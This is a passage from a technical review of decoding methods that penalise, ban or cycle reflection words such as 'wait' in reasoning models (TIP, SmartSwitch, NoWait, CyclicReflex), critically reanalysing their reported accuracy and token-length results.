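They also point to the underthinking score, which fell with TIP for every model. On AIME 2024 it went from 40.6 to 35.8 for QwQ-32B-Preview. This is the version of the score that counts right responses as zero, so it falls automatically whenever accuracy rises, whatever the reason. Dividing by the share of wrong responses again removes that effect:

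| Model | Score over wrong responses only, without TIP | With TIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | 51.6% |

The remaining wrong responses were almost as wasteful as before. For QwQ-32B-Preview, higher accuracy alone accounts for about four-fifths of the reported fall in the score. TIP may have turned some underthinking responses into right ones, which would remove them from the average over wrong responses, but the score gives little independent support for the idea.

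The role of the 600-token window is even less clear. The mean gap between switching words in QwQ-32B-Preview's AIME responses was 460 tokens without TIP and 516 with it. Both are shorter than the window, and the penalty covers the whole of any thought shorter than 600 tokens. If the gaps with TIP vary as much as the waiting times between random events, the penalty was active for about 69% of the tokens, or more if the gaps are more regular. For R1, which had a mean gap of 942 tokens with TIP, the same calculation gives 47%.

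So the largest gain came from the model for which the penalty was closest to permanent. The window is meant to make a model develop an approach before it is free to leave it. Testing that idea would require comparing TIP with an equally strong penalty that never lapses, but the longest window in Wang and colleagues' grid is 700 tokens.

### Does TIP save tokens?

Wang and colleagues don't report response lengths with TIP, which weren't their focus but interested later researchers. Multiplying the number of switching words by the mean gap between them gives a very rough estimate. With TIP, this estimate barely changes for QwQ-32B-Preview (7,401 to 7,168 tokens) and falls by a third for R1. But it leaves out the text before the first switching word and after the last one, which makes up more of the response when switching words are rare, so the apparent reduction for R1 could be largely an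 artefact.

Peng and colleagues measured length directly when they compared their own method with TIP. The averages below cover four benchmarks: AIME 2024, MATH-500, a set of school mathematics problems and a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5% → 30.4% | 11,273 → 11,037 | 55.43% → 55.93% | 6,682 → 6,591 |
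| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% → 58.3% | 10,895 → 10,892 | 80.23% → 81.98% | 6,122 → 6,046 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% → 62.5% | 8,974 → 9,060 | 79.73% → 80.93% | 5,001 → 4,998 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% → 67.5% | 10,087 → 10,195 | 84.85% → 84.90% | 5,681 → 5,723 |

TIP changed the average length by between −1.4% and +0.7%, so it hardly reduces the compute needed for reasoning. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' account, in which the model does the same amount of reasoning but tries fewer approaches.

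Peng and colleagues cut responses off at 14,336 tokens, so they couldn't measure changes in length beyond that point. When a model averages around 11,000 tokens on AIME, many of its responses must be reaching the limit. On MATH-500, where the averages are below 5,000 and the limit matters much less, the changes in length were still small, from −7.5% to +1.8%.

The accuracy results neither confirm nor contradict the original ones. Peng and colleagues ran AIME eight times, giving 240 answers and a standard error of up to 4.5 points on each difference. The 3.8-point fall for Qwen3-8B and the 2.9-point rise for the smallest model are both within that, and the average change across the four models is +0.4 points. The four models do not include QwQ-32B-Preview, for which the original gain was convincing.

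Qwen3-8B's higher overall average is probably misleading too. The gain comes entirely from programming, where accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.1%. Three other methods in the same comparison, which work quite differently from one another, also raised this model's programming accuracy to between 80% and 84%, most likely because the two unmodified runs scored unusually low.

### Sending the model back to a dropped thought

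A penalty on switching words applies whether or not the current approach deserves more time, so TIP also makes it harder for the model to leave a hopeless idea. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *SmartSwitch* and propose a selective alternative. Their method lets the model switch, evaluates the thought it just left, and sends the model back if that thought looked promising.

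The program watches the text for about a dozen cues, such as "Alternatively" and "Let me try another approach". When one appears, it pauses and passes the preceding thought to a *process reward model*, a separate model trained to score the steps of a solution. It splits thoughts of more than 200 tokens at paragraph breaks and uses the score of the last piece. If the score is below 0.7, the reasoning model continues with its new approach. Otherwise the program deletes the switch, returns to the end of the old thought and inserts a short text telling the reasoning model that the idea seems promising and to explore it thoroughly. It does this at most three times per problem.

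The inserted text begins with "Wait", so the method meant to correct excessive switching adds a reflection word where TIP would have removed one. The word's effect evidently depends on what follows it.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model has to find how many different values 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 can take when parentheses are inserted. The unmodified QwQ-32B, the successor of the preview model, answered five after 198 thoughts and 25,469 tokens. With SmartSwitch, which sent it back three times, the model gave the right answer, four, after 20,488 tokens. The wrong solution lists all four correct values but then adds (2 × 3 × 4 + 1) × 5, which isn't allowed because it moves the 1. That looks more like a mistake in checking a case than a good approach dropped too early.

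Zhang and colleagues compared their method, SmartSwitch, with TIP on one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On AIME 2024, the model scored 28.9% unmodified, 29.0% with a prompt asking for thoroughness, 31.3% with TIP and 40.0% with SmartSwitch. The 2.4-point gain from TIP is close to the 2.9 points that Peng and colleagues found for the same model. However, the appendix to *SmartSwitch* gives Wang and colleagues' persistence prompt as the template for the TIP baseline. Zhang and colleagues may have added the prompt to the penalty or used it instead, and in either case the 31.3% doesn't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

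The 40.0% is harder to accept. Zhang and colleagues also varied the threshold for sending the model back. The table gives each model's unmodified accuracy on AIME 2024 and the change, in points, at each threshold:

| Model | Unmodified | Change at 0.68 | Change at 0.69 | Change at 0.70 | Change at 0.71 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | +1.1 | +1.1 | +11.1 | +1.1 |
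| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | −2.2 | −12.2 | +11.2 | −12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | −3.0 | +0.3 | +7.0 | +0.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | −9.3 | −9.3 | +4.1 | −9.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | −6.2 | −6.2 | +7.2 | −6.2 |

Only a threshold of 0.70 gives a clear gain, and all five models show it. At the other thresholds, ten of the fifteen scores are below the unmodified model's, and the other five are at most about a point above it. The reward model's scores may cluster in a narrow range, since the five legible scores in the worked examples all lie between 0.705 and 0.712. A small change in the threshold could then switch most of the interventions on or off. But with most of them off, accuracy should return to about the unmodified level, whereas the 7B model is 12 points below that level at 0.71.

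The scores also look like single runs. Zhang and colleagues say they averaged over 32 responses per problem, which would allow scores to vary in steps of about 0.1 percentage points. Yet every SmartSwitch score behind these changes is a whole number of problems out of 30, such as 12 for the smallest model at 0.70 and 13 for the 7B model at 0.71. They mention a fixed random seed for the 32 responses, and if the seed was the same each time, all 32 would be identical. The unmodified scores don't follow this pattern, and the 72.6% for the 32B model is DeepSeek's published figure. The table may therefore compare one lucky run per model with properly averaged baselines.

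There's some evidence that selection matters. On AIME 2025, the 1.5B model scored 20.0% unmodified and 18.9% when the program sent it back at every switch, up to the same limit of three. It scored between 21.1% and 24.8% with three other reward models, and reached 36.7% only with the one Zhang and colleagues chose. Sending the model back indiscriminately didn't help, at least in this form, but choosing well which thoughts to resume might help a little. The 36.7% again corresponds to a whole number of problems.

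SmartSwitch changed the average response length on AIME 2024 by between −14% and +2%, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues report larger time savings, including 35% for the 7B model. That saving is hard to explain, because the model's responses became only 3% shorter and SmartSwitch had to run a second 7-billion-parameter model alongside it.

Peng and colleagues also object to indiscriminate penalties, but they try to solve the problem through training rather than by adjusting the logits when the model answers. When the model can finish a thought it had dropped, they pair the finished version with what the model originally wrote after dropping the thought, and train it to prefer the finished version. The trained models used 19% to 35% fewer tokens than the originals on average and were 1.9 to 4.0 points more accurate.

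Peng and colleagues also tested whether models could recover from a wrong first thought, which would be a useful test for TIP. They collected responses whose first thought another model had judged wrong, and had the tested model continue from that thought. Unmodified, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the right answer in 13.2% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 23.5%. After training, the figures were 20.3% and 26.6%, so learning to persist hadn't made the models worse at recovering. TIP makes every early switch harder and could well lower the recovery rate, but they ran this test only on the original and trained models.

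## A complete ban on reflection words

NoWait bans its seventeen words for the whole of the reasoning, whereas TIP's penalty ends after a few hundred tokens. Wang, Feng and colleagues released NoWait in June 2025, aiming to shorten responses without making them less accurate. They published the work that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, and claimed in the abstract that it cut length by up to 27% to 51% "without compromising model utility".

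### What a ban does to the next word

At each step, the program in effect removes the banned tokens from the draw. If they had a total probability of $p$, every other token $v$ ends up with

$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{1 - p}$$

When $p$ is 5%, the other tokens become only 1.05 times as likely, but when $p$ is 95%, they become 20 times as likely. In this invented example, "Wait" is almost certain:

| Next token | Unmodified | With a penalty of 3 | With a ban |
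| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 95% | 48.6% | 0% |
| So | 3% | 30.8% | 60% |
| Therefore | 1% | 10.3% | 20% |
| All others together | 1% | 10.3% | 20% |

A ban therefore changes the text most where the model was most likely to reflect. Wang, Feng and colleagues describe NoWait as raising the model's threshold for reflection, so that it reflects only when necessary. That description fits a finite penalty better, since a ban blocks the words even when the model strongly favors them. It could still be true of reflection itself, because a model can check its work without using any of the seventeen banned words.

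The last row of the table shows how a ban can force the model to choose a very unlikely token. With top_p at 0.95, unmodified decoding would pick "Wait" every time here. After the ban, the next token has to come from the remaining 5% of the probability, which includes some very odd candidates. This seems to have happened in a response printed by Wang, Feng and colleagues. QvQ-72B-Preview, a model that reasons about images and video, replaces three banned English words with Chinese or Spanish equivalents. It describes a pendulum moving without "任何" ("any") external forces, then "另一个" ("another") pendulum, then "otros" ("other") factors.

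A ban also doesn't reproduce the responses the model writes when it happens not to reflect. Getting those would require sampling many complete responses and discarding every one that contains a banned word. Few responses would survive if they followed a line of reasoning that nearly always leads to a "wait". NoWait lets the model begin such lines of reasoning as often as before and only blocks the "wait" itself.

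This can happen many times in one response. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted 4.42 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens when QwQ-32B solved MATH-500 problems. At that rate, the model's average AIME 2024 response would contain about 60.

They also measured how closely the word tracks mistakes. They took correct partial solutions, made copies with one arithmetic error inserted, and had models continue both versions. One model, a version of OLMo-3 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) trained with reinforcement learning, wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of those without. This model is therefore more likely to write "wait" after a mistake, but a ban could still do little harm. At a hypothetical rate of one error in every twenty passages, a ban would remove six or seven uses of "wait" that followed no error for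 each one that did. A ban would do more harm to models that make more mistakes.

### Results on mathematics and science

Wang, Feng and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-32B, which all have about 32 billion parameters or fewer and which they class as RL-trained. Each cell gives the result without the ban, then with it.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens | Change in tokens |
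| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.25% → 95.50% | 7,542 → 5,267 | −30% |
| | AIME 2024 | 73.33% → 71.33% | 14,142 → 11,907 | −16% |
| | AIME 2025 | 66.67% → 68.00% | 15,240 → 10,548 | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.00% → 96.00% | 6,366 → 4,524 | −29% |
| | AIME 2024 | 70.00% → 69.33% | 15,161 → 11,185 | −26% |
| | AIME 2025 | 59.33% → 62.67% | 16,257 → 12,490 | −23% |
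| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.50% → 96.67% | 6,424 → 5,560 | −13% |
| | AIME 2024 | 81.33% → 83.33% | 12,720 → 10,732 | −16% |
| | AIME 2025 | 66.67% → 64.44% | 14,987 → 12,930 | −14% |

The token savings are consistent. They're also mostly below the range in the abstract, which reaches 51% only because of the image results.

The accuracy changes on AIME are too small to interpret individually. Wang, Feng and colleagues say they ran each benchmark five times, so each AIME score is based on 150 answers. QwQ-32B's loss of 2 points on AIME 2024 amounts to three answers, and its gain on AIME 2025 amounts to two. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to about 6 points from random sampling.

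The six AIME changes average to a gain of 0.3 points, with a standard error of at most 2.2. An average loss of more than about 4 points is therefore unlikely for these models on these exams, but a loss of 2 points is quite possible and would matter to someone choosing between models.

Three of the accuracies can't come from five complete runs. A score of 91.25% on AMC 2023 would require 182.5 right answers out of 200. The 96.67% for Qwen3-32B doesn't fit 200 answers either, and its 64.44% on AIME 2025 doesn't fit 150. Both Qwen3-32B scores match three runs, so the number of runs evidently varied. The paper prints the AIME 2025 change as −2.67, although 66.67 minus 64.44 is 2.23. A fall of 2.67 points would give 64.00%, or 96 right answers out of 150, so the printed change may be left over from an earlier version of the table. The 0.44-point discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusions.

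With the ban, Qwen3-32B's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, fell from 69.19% to 63.13%, about 12 questions out of 198, while the model used 15% fewer tokens. The drop is as large as the biggest gain in the table above, though Wang, Feng and colleagues call it slight. They also report that the ban raised the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 53.54% to 76.26% on GPQA. This is probably an error, since it would put Qwen3-4B well above Qwen3-32B.

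### Gains from finishing in time

Banning words shouldn't add to a model's knowledge of mathematics, so the two large gains on AMC 2023 need another explanation. Reflection may sometimes lead the model to abandon a right answer. The scoring rule could also explain the gains. A response that reaches 32,768 tokens before it finishes reasoning counts as wrong, even if the model had already found the right answer, and is included in the average length as 32,768 tokens. A ban that shortens responses lets more of them finish, so accuracy can rise even if the reasoning doesn't improve.

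A few runaway responses could explain much of the drop in average length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 6 points on AMC with the ban, or 12 answers out of 200. Suppose those 12 responses ran to the token limit without the ban and took about 4,500 tokens, the new average, with it. They alone would lower the average length by about 1,700 tokens, out of a total reduction of 1,842. The ban would then have kept 6% of the responses from running to the limit and barely shortened the rest. By the same calculation, QwQ-32B's gain of 4.25 points would account for about half of its reduction.

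The published averages can't show whether this happened. The median length, or the share of responses that reached the limit, would help settle it. Stopping runaway responses helps anyone with a fixed token budget, but it's a different benefit from removing needless checks in ordinary responses. A simple loop detector might also stop runaway responses.

Wang, Feng and colleagues ran QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the mathematics problems without a chat template, the markers that present a question in the format the model saw during training. This may also have made runaway responses more common than usual. Unmodified QwQ-32B scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 in their test, compared with the 79.5% that Zhang and colleagues list in *SmartSwitch*. Qwen3-32B did get its template and was the only model that didn't improve on AMC, but it started at 97.5% and had almost no room to improve.

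### Comparison with other ways to shorten reasoning

NoThinking tries to skip the reasoning altogether by filling in the reasoning part of the response with a statement that the thinking is finished. The model then continues from there. On AIME 2024, this lowered scores from 73.3% to 46.7% for QwQ-32B and from 70.0% to 34.7% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The score of Qwen3-32B, which its developers trained to answer without reasoning when asked, fell from 81.3% to 25.3%.

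NoWait was far more accurate than NoThinking in every case, but Wang, Feng and colleagues forced the NoThinking runs to answer after 10,000 tokens and let the others continue to 32,768. QwQ-32B still averaged 7,980 tokens with NoThinking, so it was evidently reasoning anyway, and the lower limit must have cut off many of its responses. The limit can't explain much of the loss of accuracy for Qwen3-32B, which averaged only 2,511 tokens.

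The paper compares two more methods on QwQ-32B-Preview, the older model from the TIP experiments. Token-Budget asks the model to estimate how many tokens a problem needs and then tells it to stay below that number. O1-Pruner retrains the model to give shorter responses.

| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | AMC 2023 accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 42.00% | 8,979 | 82.50% | 4,143 |
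| Token-Budget | 46.67% | 8,734 | 82.50% | 3,636 |
| O1-Pruner | 33.33% | 4,289 | 77.50% | 2,399 |
| NoWait | 42.00% | 5,764 | 86.00% | 3,396 |

Token-Budget hardly shortened the AIME responses, which fits the view that instructions about length have little effect on reasoning models. O1-Pruner saved the most tokens and lost the most accuracy. NoWait lies between them and needs no training. The comparison doesn't show that NoWait is better than O1-Pruner at a given length, because nobody tuned them to produce responses of equal length.

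NoWait's AIME results can be roughly compared with TIP's on the same model and exam. TIP raised accuracy by 5.8 points and, by a rough estimate, barely changed the output length, while NoWait removed 36% of the tokens and did not change measured accuracy. But each score rests on perhaps 150 answers, so NoWait's true effect could be a gain or loss of several points, and these results don't establish that the wider ban gives up TIP's accuracy gain in exchange for shorter outputs.

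### Images and video

Wang, Feng and colleagues also applied the ban to two models that answer questions about images, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking from Moonshot AI and the larger QvQ-72B-Preview from the Qwen team. They tested the models on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, which contain college-level questions with images; MathVista, which covers mathematics with diagrams and charts; and EMMA-mini, whose problems require reasoning about image and text together.

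| Benchmark | Kimi-VL accuracy | Change in tokens | QvQ accuracy | Change in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | 61.27% → 58.73% | −51% | 65.77% → 63.79% | −21% |
| MMMU | 57.00% → 55.20% | −40% | 66.85% → 66.74% | −21% |
| MathVista | 71.50% → 69.40% | −43% | 73.54% → 70.92% | −30% |
| EMMA-mini | 34.75% → 27.50% | −60% | 32.00% → 28.00% | −26% |

Accuracy fell in all eight comparisons. If the ban had no effect and each change were an independent coin toss, eight drops out of eight would happen about once in 256 tries. The benchmarks aren't fully independent, since MMMU-Pro is a revision of MMMU, but chance is still a poor explanation.

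The losses on EMMA-mini are the clearest. Kimi-VL answered 139 of the 400 questions correctly without the ban and 110 with it, a drop of a fifth. Even if these are single runs, the drop is more than twice its standard error. QvQ's loss of 16 answers is consistent with this, though it could be chance on its own.

QvQ was the only model tested on video questions. On MMVU, which tests expert knowledge, the ban lowered its accuracy from 64.10% to 62.20% and made its responses 27% shorter. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning, its accuracy stayed at about 22.5% and its responses became 20% shorter.

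These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract, which says that utility isn't compromised. The body of the paper is more careful and describes Kimi-VL's average loss of 3.42 points as modest. Some users would gladly accept that loss to halve the number of tokens, but it is still a loss of utility. The model with the largest savings in the headline range also lost the most accuracy, and the savings were smaller in mathematics, where accuracy looks unharmed.

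### An independent rerun

Song and colleagues reran NoWait on six models with their shorter word list in *ThinkBrake* (Findings of ACL, July 2026). The token savings mostly replicated, but the accuracy on AIME did not.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.1% → 66.7% | 76.2% → 66.7% | 95.3% → 96.4% | 64.1% → 68.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.8% → 56.7% | 59.6% → 50.0% | 96.0% → 94.6% | 51.0% → 57.6% |
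| Qwen3-14B | 71.7% → 70.0% | 69.2% → 56.7% | 96.8% → 95.2% | 60.6% → 62.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% → 66.7% | 68.3% → 56.7% | 97.0% → 95.8% | 65.2% → 60.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% → 40.0% | 37.6% → 26.7% | 93.8% → 91.2% | 48.0% → 43.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 67.5% → 63.3% | 63.7% → 53.3% | 71.1% → 70.8% | 62.6% → 63.1% |

All twelve AIME scores fell, by 9.3 points on average, while the responses became 9% to 37% shorter. The drop is more surprising because Song and colleagues gave most models a tighter token limit. That limit cuts off more of the unmodified model's long responses, so it should have made the ban look better.

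Song and colleagues say they averaged the AIME results over 32 runs, but the twelve NoWait scores seem to come from single runs. Each equals a whole number of problems out of 30, while most of the scores from unmodified decoding don't. A single run of 30 problems has a standard error of up to 9 points, so the individual drops are weak evidence. The average over all twelve has a standard error of only about 2.5 points, so sampling noise can't plausibly explain a drop of 9.3.

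A difference in set-up might explain part of the accuracy loss. The other borrowed methods that Song and colleagues tested on Qwen3-4B-Thinking also lost accuracy, and their AIME scores also look like single runs. If the team ran all the borrowed methods with different sampling settings from the unmodified models, part of the loss would come from the settings rather than the ban.

The rerun also contradicts the original less than it first appears to. Five of its six models were trained mainly by imitation, and Wang, Feng and colleagues also report losses on AIME for distilled models. The two studies disagree mainly about Qwen3-32B, the only RL-trained model in the rerun. In the original it gained 2.0 points on AIME 2024 and lost 2.2 on AIME 2025, while in the rerun it lost 9.1 and 11.6. The rerun's two NoWait scores are based on only 60 answers, too few to settle the disagreement on their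 own. But both groups found that the model lost 5 or 6 points on GPQA Diamond, which makes that loss harder to dismiss.

The effects were milder on easier tests. On MATH-500, the ban shortened reasoning by 18% to 31%. Five of the six models lost accuracy, and the average across all six fell by 1.0 point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average loss was 0.6 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the ban lengthened the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking by 15% and of Qwen3-32B by 9%, and both models lost accuracy.

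The savings mostly disappear when models choose and call software tools. On average across six such tests, five of the models used 5% to 11% fewer tokens, and their accuracy changed by between −2.4 and +1.0 points. Models probably do less repeated checking when they have to pick the right function, so there is less to remove.

### Suppressing reflection without banning words

A larger experiment suggests that QwQ-32B, at least, can do without much of its reflection on easier mathematics. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, record the model's activations at the start of each paragraph of reasoning, average them separately for paragraphs that reflect and paragraphs that don't, and take the difference between the two averages as a "reflection direction". Instead of changing the logits, they subtract a multiple of this direction from the activations at the start of each new paragraph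 as the model writes. The model can still write "wait", but it is less likely to begin a reflective step.

At the strongest setting Yan and colleagues report, QwQ-32B's reasoning on MATH-500 became 20.9% shorter and its accuracy fell from 93.06% to 92.72%. On GSM8K, its reasoning became 32.4% shorter and its accuracy fell from 96.50% to 96.36%. They averaged over ten runs, so each MATH-500 score rests on 5,000 answers and the difference has a standard error of at most about half a point. A 2-point loss would almost certainly have shown up, whereas it could have gone unnoticed in any of the AIME results for NoWait.

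This supports the idea behind NoWait more than it supports the ban. The steering acts only at the start of a paragraph and never makes a word impossible, so the model can still reflect if its tendency to do so is strong enough, as it can under a finite penalty. QwQ-32B also solves over 90% of these problems without help, so few of its responses contain a mistake that it would need to catch by reflecting.

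## Penalties that alternate with encouragement

TIP, NoWait and the steering experiment all push the model towards less reflection. But CyclicReflex, which Fan and colleagues first released in June 2025, raises the logits of reflection words for a few hundred tokens, lowers them for the next few hundred, and repeats this until the response ends.

### The case for both directions

Fan and colleagues argue that reflection words can be too rare as well as too common. A model that uses too few settles on an answer before it has thought the problem through (*under-reflection*), while one that uses too many keeps looping back through "wait" and may abandon a right answer it had already reached (*over-reflection*). A constant penalty only helps with over-reflection and probably makes under-reflection worse. Their test of TIP is consistent with this, since a penalty of 3 led to more correct answers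 on hard problems but fewer on easy ones.

To illustrate over-reflection, they draw single responses as paths on a map, with darker shading where a reasoning step is closer to the right answer. The over-reflecting path enters a dark region and then leaves it, and a reflection word begins each sharp turn. A few selected paths can't show how common this is. Yan and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B was less accurate when more of its reasoning steps were reflective, but they point out that hard problems could cause both the reflection and the lower accuracy.

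The examples of under-reflection are weaker because too little reflection isn't the obvious cause of the failures, although more might have helped in all three. In one, the model has to count the five-person subcommittees with members from both parties. Unmodified decoding gave the correct expression, C(14,5) − C(8,5) − C(6,5), but didn't work out the number, 1,940. In another, the model found the right value for a product of sines, 9/256, with unmodified decoding, then changed it to 3/256 while writing up the answer. In the third, the model twice wrote, in sentences beginning with "Wait", that x = 9 doesn't satisfy an inequality, but still left 9 in its solution.

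If some problems need more reflection and others need less, no constant adjustment suits them all, but it also doesn't follow that each response needs more and less in turn. Alternating is a hedge for when nobody knows whether a problem needs more reflection or less.

### One cycle of the wave

At token position $t$, the program adds the same amount to the logit of every reflection word:

$$\delta(t) = A\left|\,4\cdot\frac{(t - C/4) \bmod C}{C} - 2\,\right| - A$$

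$A$ is the largest adjustment and $C$ is the length of a cycle in tokens. The adjustment follows a triangular wave between $+A$ and $-A$. When Fan and colleagues tried amplitudes of 4, 5 and 6 with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, a period of 600 tokens worked best with all three. The table shows how one cycle with $A = 5$ and $C = 600$ affects a reflection word whose probability would otherwise be 5% or 95%.

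| Token | Adjustment | Word at 5% | Word at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 150 | +5 | 88.7% | 99.96% |
| 300 | 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 450 | −5 | 0.04% | 11.3% |
| 600 | 0 | 5% | 95% |

The adjustment averages zero over a cycle, but it still changes the average probabilities. A reflection word whose original probability stayed at 5% would average about 22% over the cycle, and one that stayed at 95% would average about 78%. The adjustment therefore makes unlikely reflection words more common and almost certain ones less common.

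As with TIP, the sampling temperature probably made the real swings larger. At the team's setting of 0.6, an adjustment of 5 would become 8.3.

### Accuracy and length

Fan and colleagues compared CyclicReflex with unmodified decoding, TIP and a version of s1 that omits the fine-tuning but still adds "Wait" when the model tries to stop. They measured length in words.

| Model | Benchmark | Unmodified | TIP | s1 | CyclicReflex | Words, unmodified → CyclicReflex |
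| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 74% | 75% | 73% | 77% | 1,253 → 1,213 |
| | AIME 2024 | 23% | 23% | 17% | 30% | 3,584 → 3,547 |
| | AIME 2025 | 19% | 20% | 20% | 23% | 3,442 → 3,468 |
| | AMC 2023 | 63% | 63% | 45% | 65% | 1,856 → 1,839 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 86% | 87% | 83% | 89% | 785 → 778 |
| | AIME 2024 | 43% | 43% | 33% | 50% | 2,878 → 2,868 |
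| | AIME 2025 | 31% | 30% | 33% | 37% | 3,193 → 3,190 |
| | AMC 2023 | 81% | 85% | 85% | 90% | 1,301 → 1,229 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 83% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 1,197 → 1,108 |
| | AIME 2024 | 42% | 47% | 43% | 53% | 3,594 → 3,455 |
| | AIME 2025 | 30% | 27% | 27% | 37% | 3,922 → 3,857 |
| | AMC 2023 | 81% | 85% | 75% | 90% | 1,952 → 1,942 |

CyclicReflex has the highest accuracy in every row, and it changed response length by between −7% and +1%. Like TIP, it is a method for raising accuracy, and it saves almost no compute. The s1 responses were 4% to 76% longer than the unmodified ones and often less accurate, but the team capped every response at 8,192 tokens, which disadvantages methods that lengthen responses.

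CyclicReflex again had higher accuracy than unmodified decoding for the distilled models on GPQA Diamond and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Its responses were about as long as TIP's. TIP lowered the accuracy of the 7B and 8B models on LiveCodeBench. CyclicReflex also raised the LiveCodeBench scores of three Qwen3 models, from 58% to 61% for the 4B, from 59% to 63% for the 8B and from 63% to 67% for the 14B.

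The AIME gains average 7 points for the distilled models, but their size is doubtful. Every CyclicReflex score on AIME equals a whole number of problems out of 30, and every average length is a whole number of words divided by 30, so each result almost certainly comes from a single run. A single AIME run has a standard error of up to 9 points. The team also searched for good values of $A$ and $C$, apparently on the test problems themselves, while unmodified decoding has nothing to tune. The best of 20 equally good but noisy settings would look almost two standard errors better than it really is.

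TIP also got a search, but its average gain on the same six AIME comparisons was only 0.3 points. If both searches were equally thorough, selection can't explain why CyclicReflex did better than TIP.

The baselines were also weak. Unmodified Qwen3-4B scored 60% on MATH-500 and 13% on AIME 2024, whereas Song and colleagues measured 96.0% and 68.8% in *ThinkBrake*. The token cap must explain part of the difference, and the prompt may too, because it told the models to keep their responses short. CyclicReflex raised the scores to 68% and 23%, but the model was performing far below its ability, so the method could help much less in a normal set-up.

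### Is it the cycle that matters?

The period had a larger effect than the amplitude, and the best period varies by benchmark. The team searched periods between 200 and 1,000 tokens for MATH-500 and AMC, and between 1,000 and 2,000 for AIME. Someone with a new set of problems would have to guess the period or run their own search. The wave worked best when it started at zero and rose, so early encouragement may matter.

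The most useful comparison is with simpler adjustments to the same words, all on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Adjustment | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86% | 43% | 31% | 81% |
| Constant penalty (TIP) | 87% | 43% | 30% | 85% |
| Constant boost | 85% | 40% | 33% | 83% |
| Random noise | 82% | 41% | 30% | 79% |
| Boost that falls steadily into a penalty | 87% | 45% | 33% | 87% |
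| CyclicReflex | 89% | 50% | 37% | 90% |

The steadily falling adjustment also encourages reflection and then discourages it, but only once. CyclicReflex beats it by about ten problems on MATH-500 and by one or two on each of the other tests. These margins are weak evidence that repeating the cycle helps, particularly if CyclicReflex was tuned more carefully. The comparison does suggest that both encouraging and discouraging reflection works better than doing only one, though the differences are still small.

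The exact word list seems to matter little. In one variant, the program started with a few seed words such as "wait" and "but". Whenever a listed word ranked first and the second token's logit was closer to the first's than to the third's, the program added the second token to the list. This added words like "hmm" and "perhaps", and the scores were almost identical.

### Recovering from a wrong start

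Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could correct its own mistakes. They took 50 MATH-500 problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had answered wrongly, put the first quarter, the first half or all of the wrong reasoning into the prompt, and had the model answer again five times. CyclicReflex was more accurate than unmodified decoding at every length, and its lead grew as the misleading text got longer. TIP did much worse than CyclicReflex. In one example, the wrong reasoning included the false claim that 17, 53, 71 and 97 each have digits that add up to 8. With unmodified decoding, the model accepted this and answered 4, but with CyclicReflex it double-checked, excluded 97 and answered 3.

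This is the most direct evidence in the paper that suppression can remove checks the model needs. It is weaker evidence about alternation. The model has to notice the error soon after the misleading text ends, which is when the wave first encourages reflection and TIP applies its penalty. A constant boost might have done just as well, but the test didn't include one. The test also slightly favours any alternative to unmodified decoding, because the team picked problems on which unmodified decoding had failed.

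### The analogy with learning rates

The idea for the wave came from optimisation. Gradient descent minimises a function by repeatedly stepping downhill, and the *learning rate* sets the size of each step. Progress stalls if the steps are too small, while steps that are too large overshoot and can make the process diverge. Fan and colleagues compare using too few reflection words to taking steps that are too small, and using too many to taking steps that are too large. Researchers often train neural networks with learning rates that rise and fall in cycles. For some functions, mathematicians have proved that mixing long and short steps converges faster than any constant step size.

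A small example shows why mixing step sizes can work. When gradient descent minimises $(x^2 + 10y^2)/2$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta$ and $y$ by $1 - 10\eta$. A step of 1 sets $x$ to zero but multiplies $y$ by $-9$, so repeating it makes $y$ diverge. A step of 0.1 sets $y$ to zero and shrinks $x$ by only a tenth. One step of each size, in either order, reaches the minimum exactly. The best constant step, 2/11, leaves 67% of the error after two steps.

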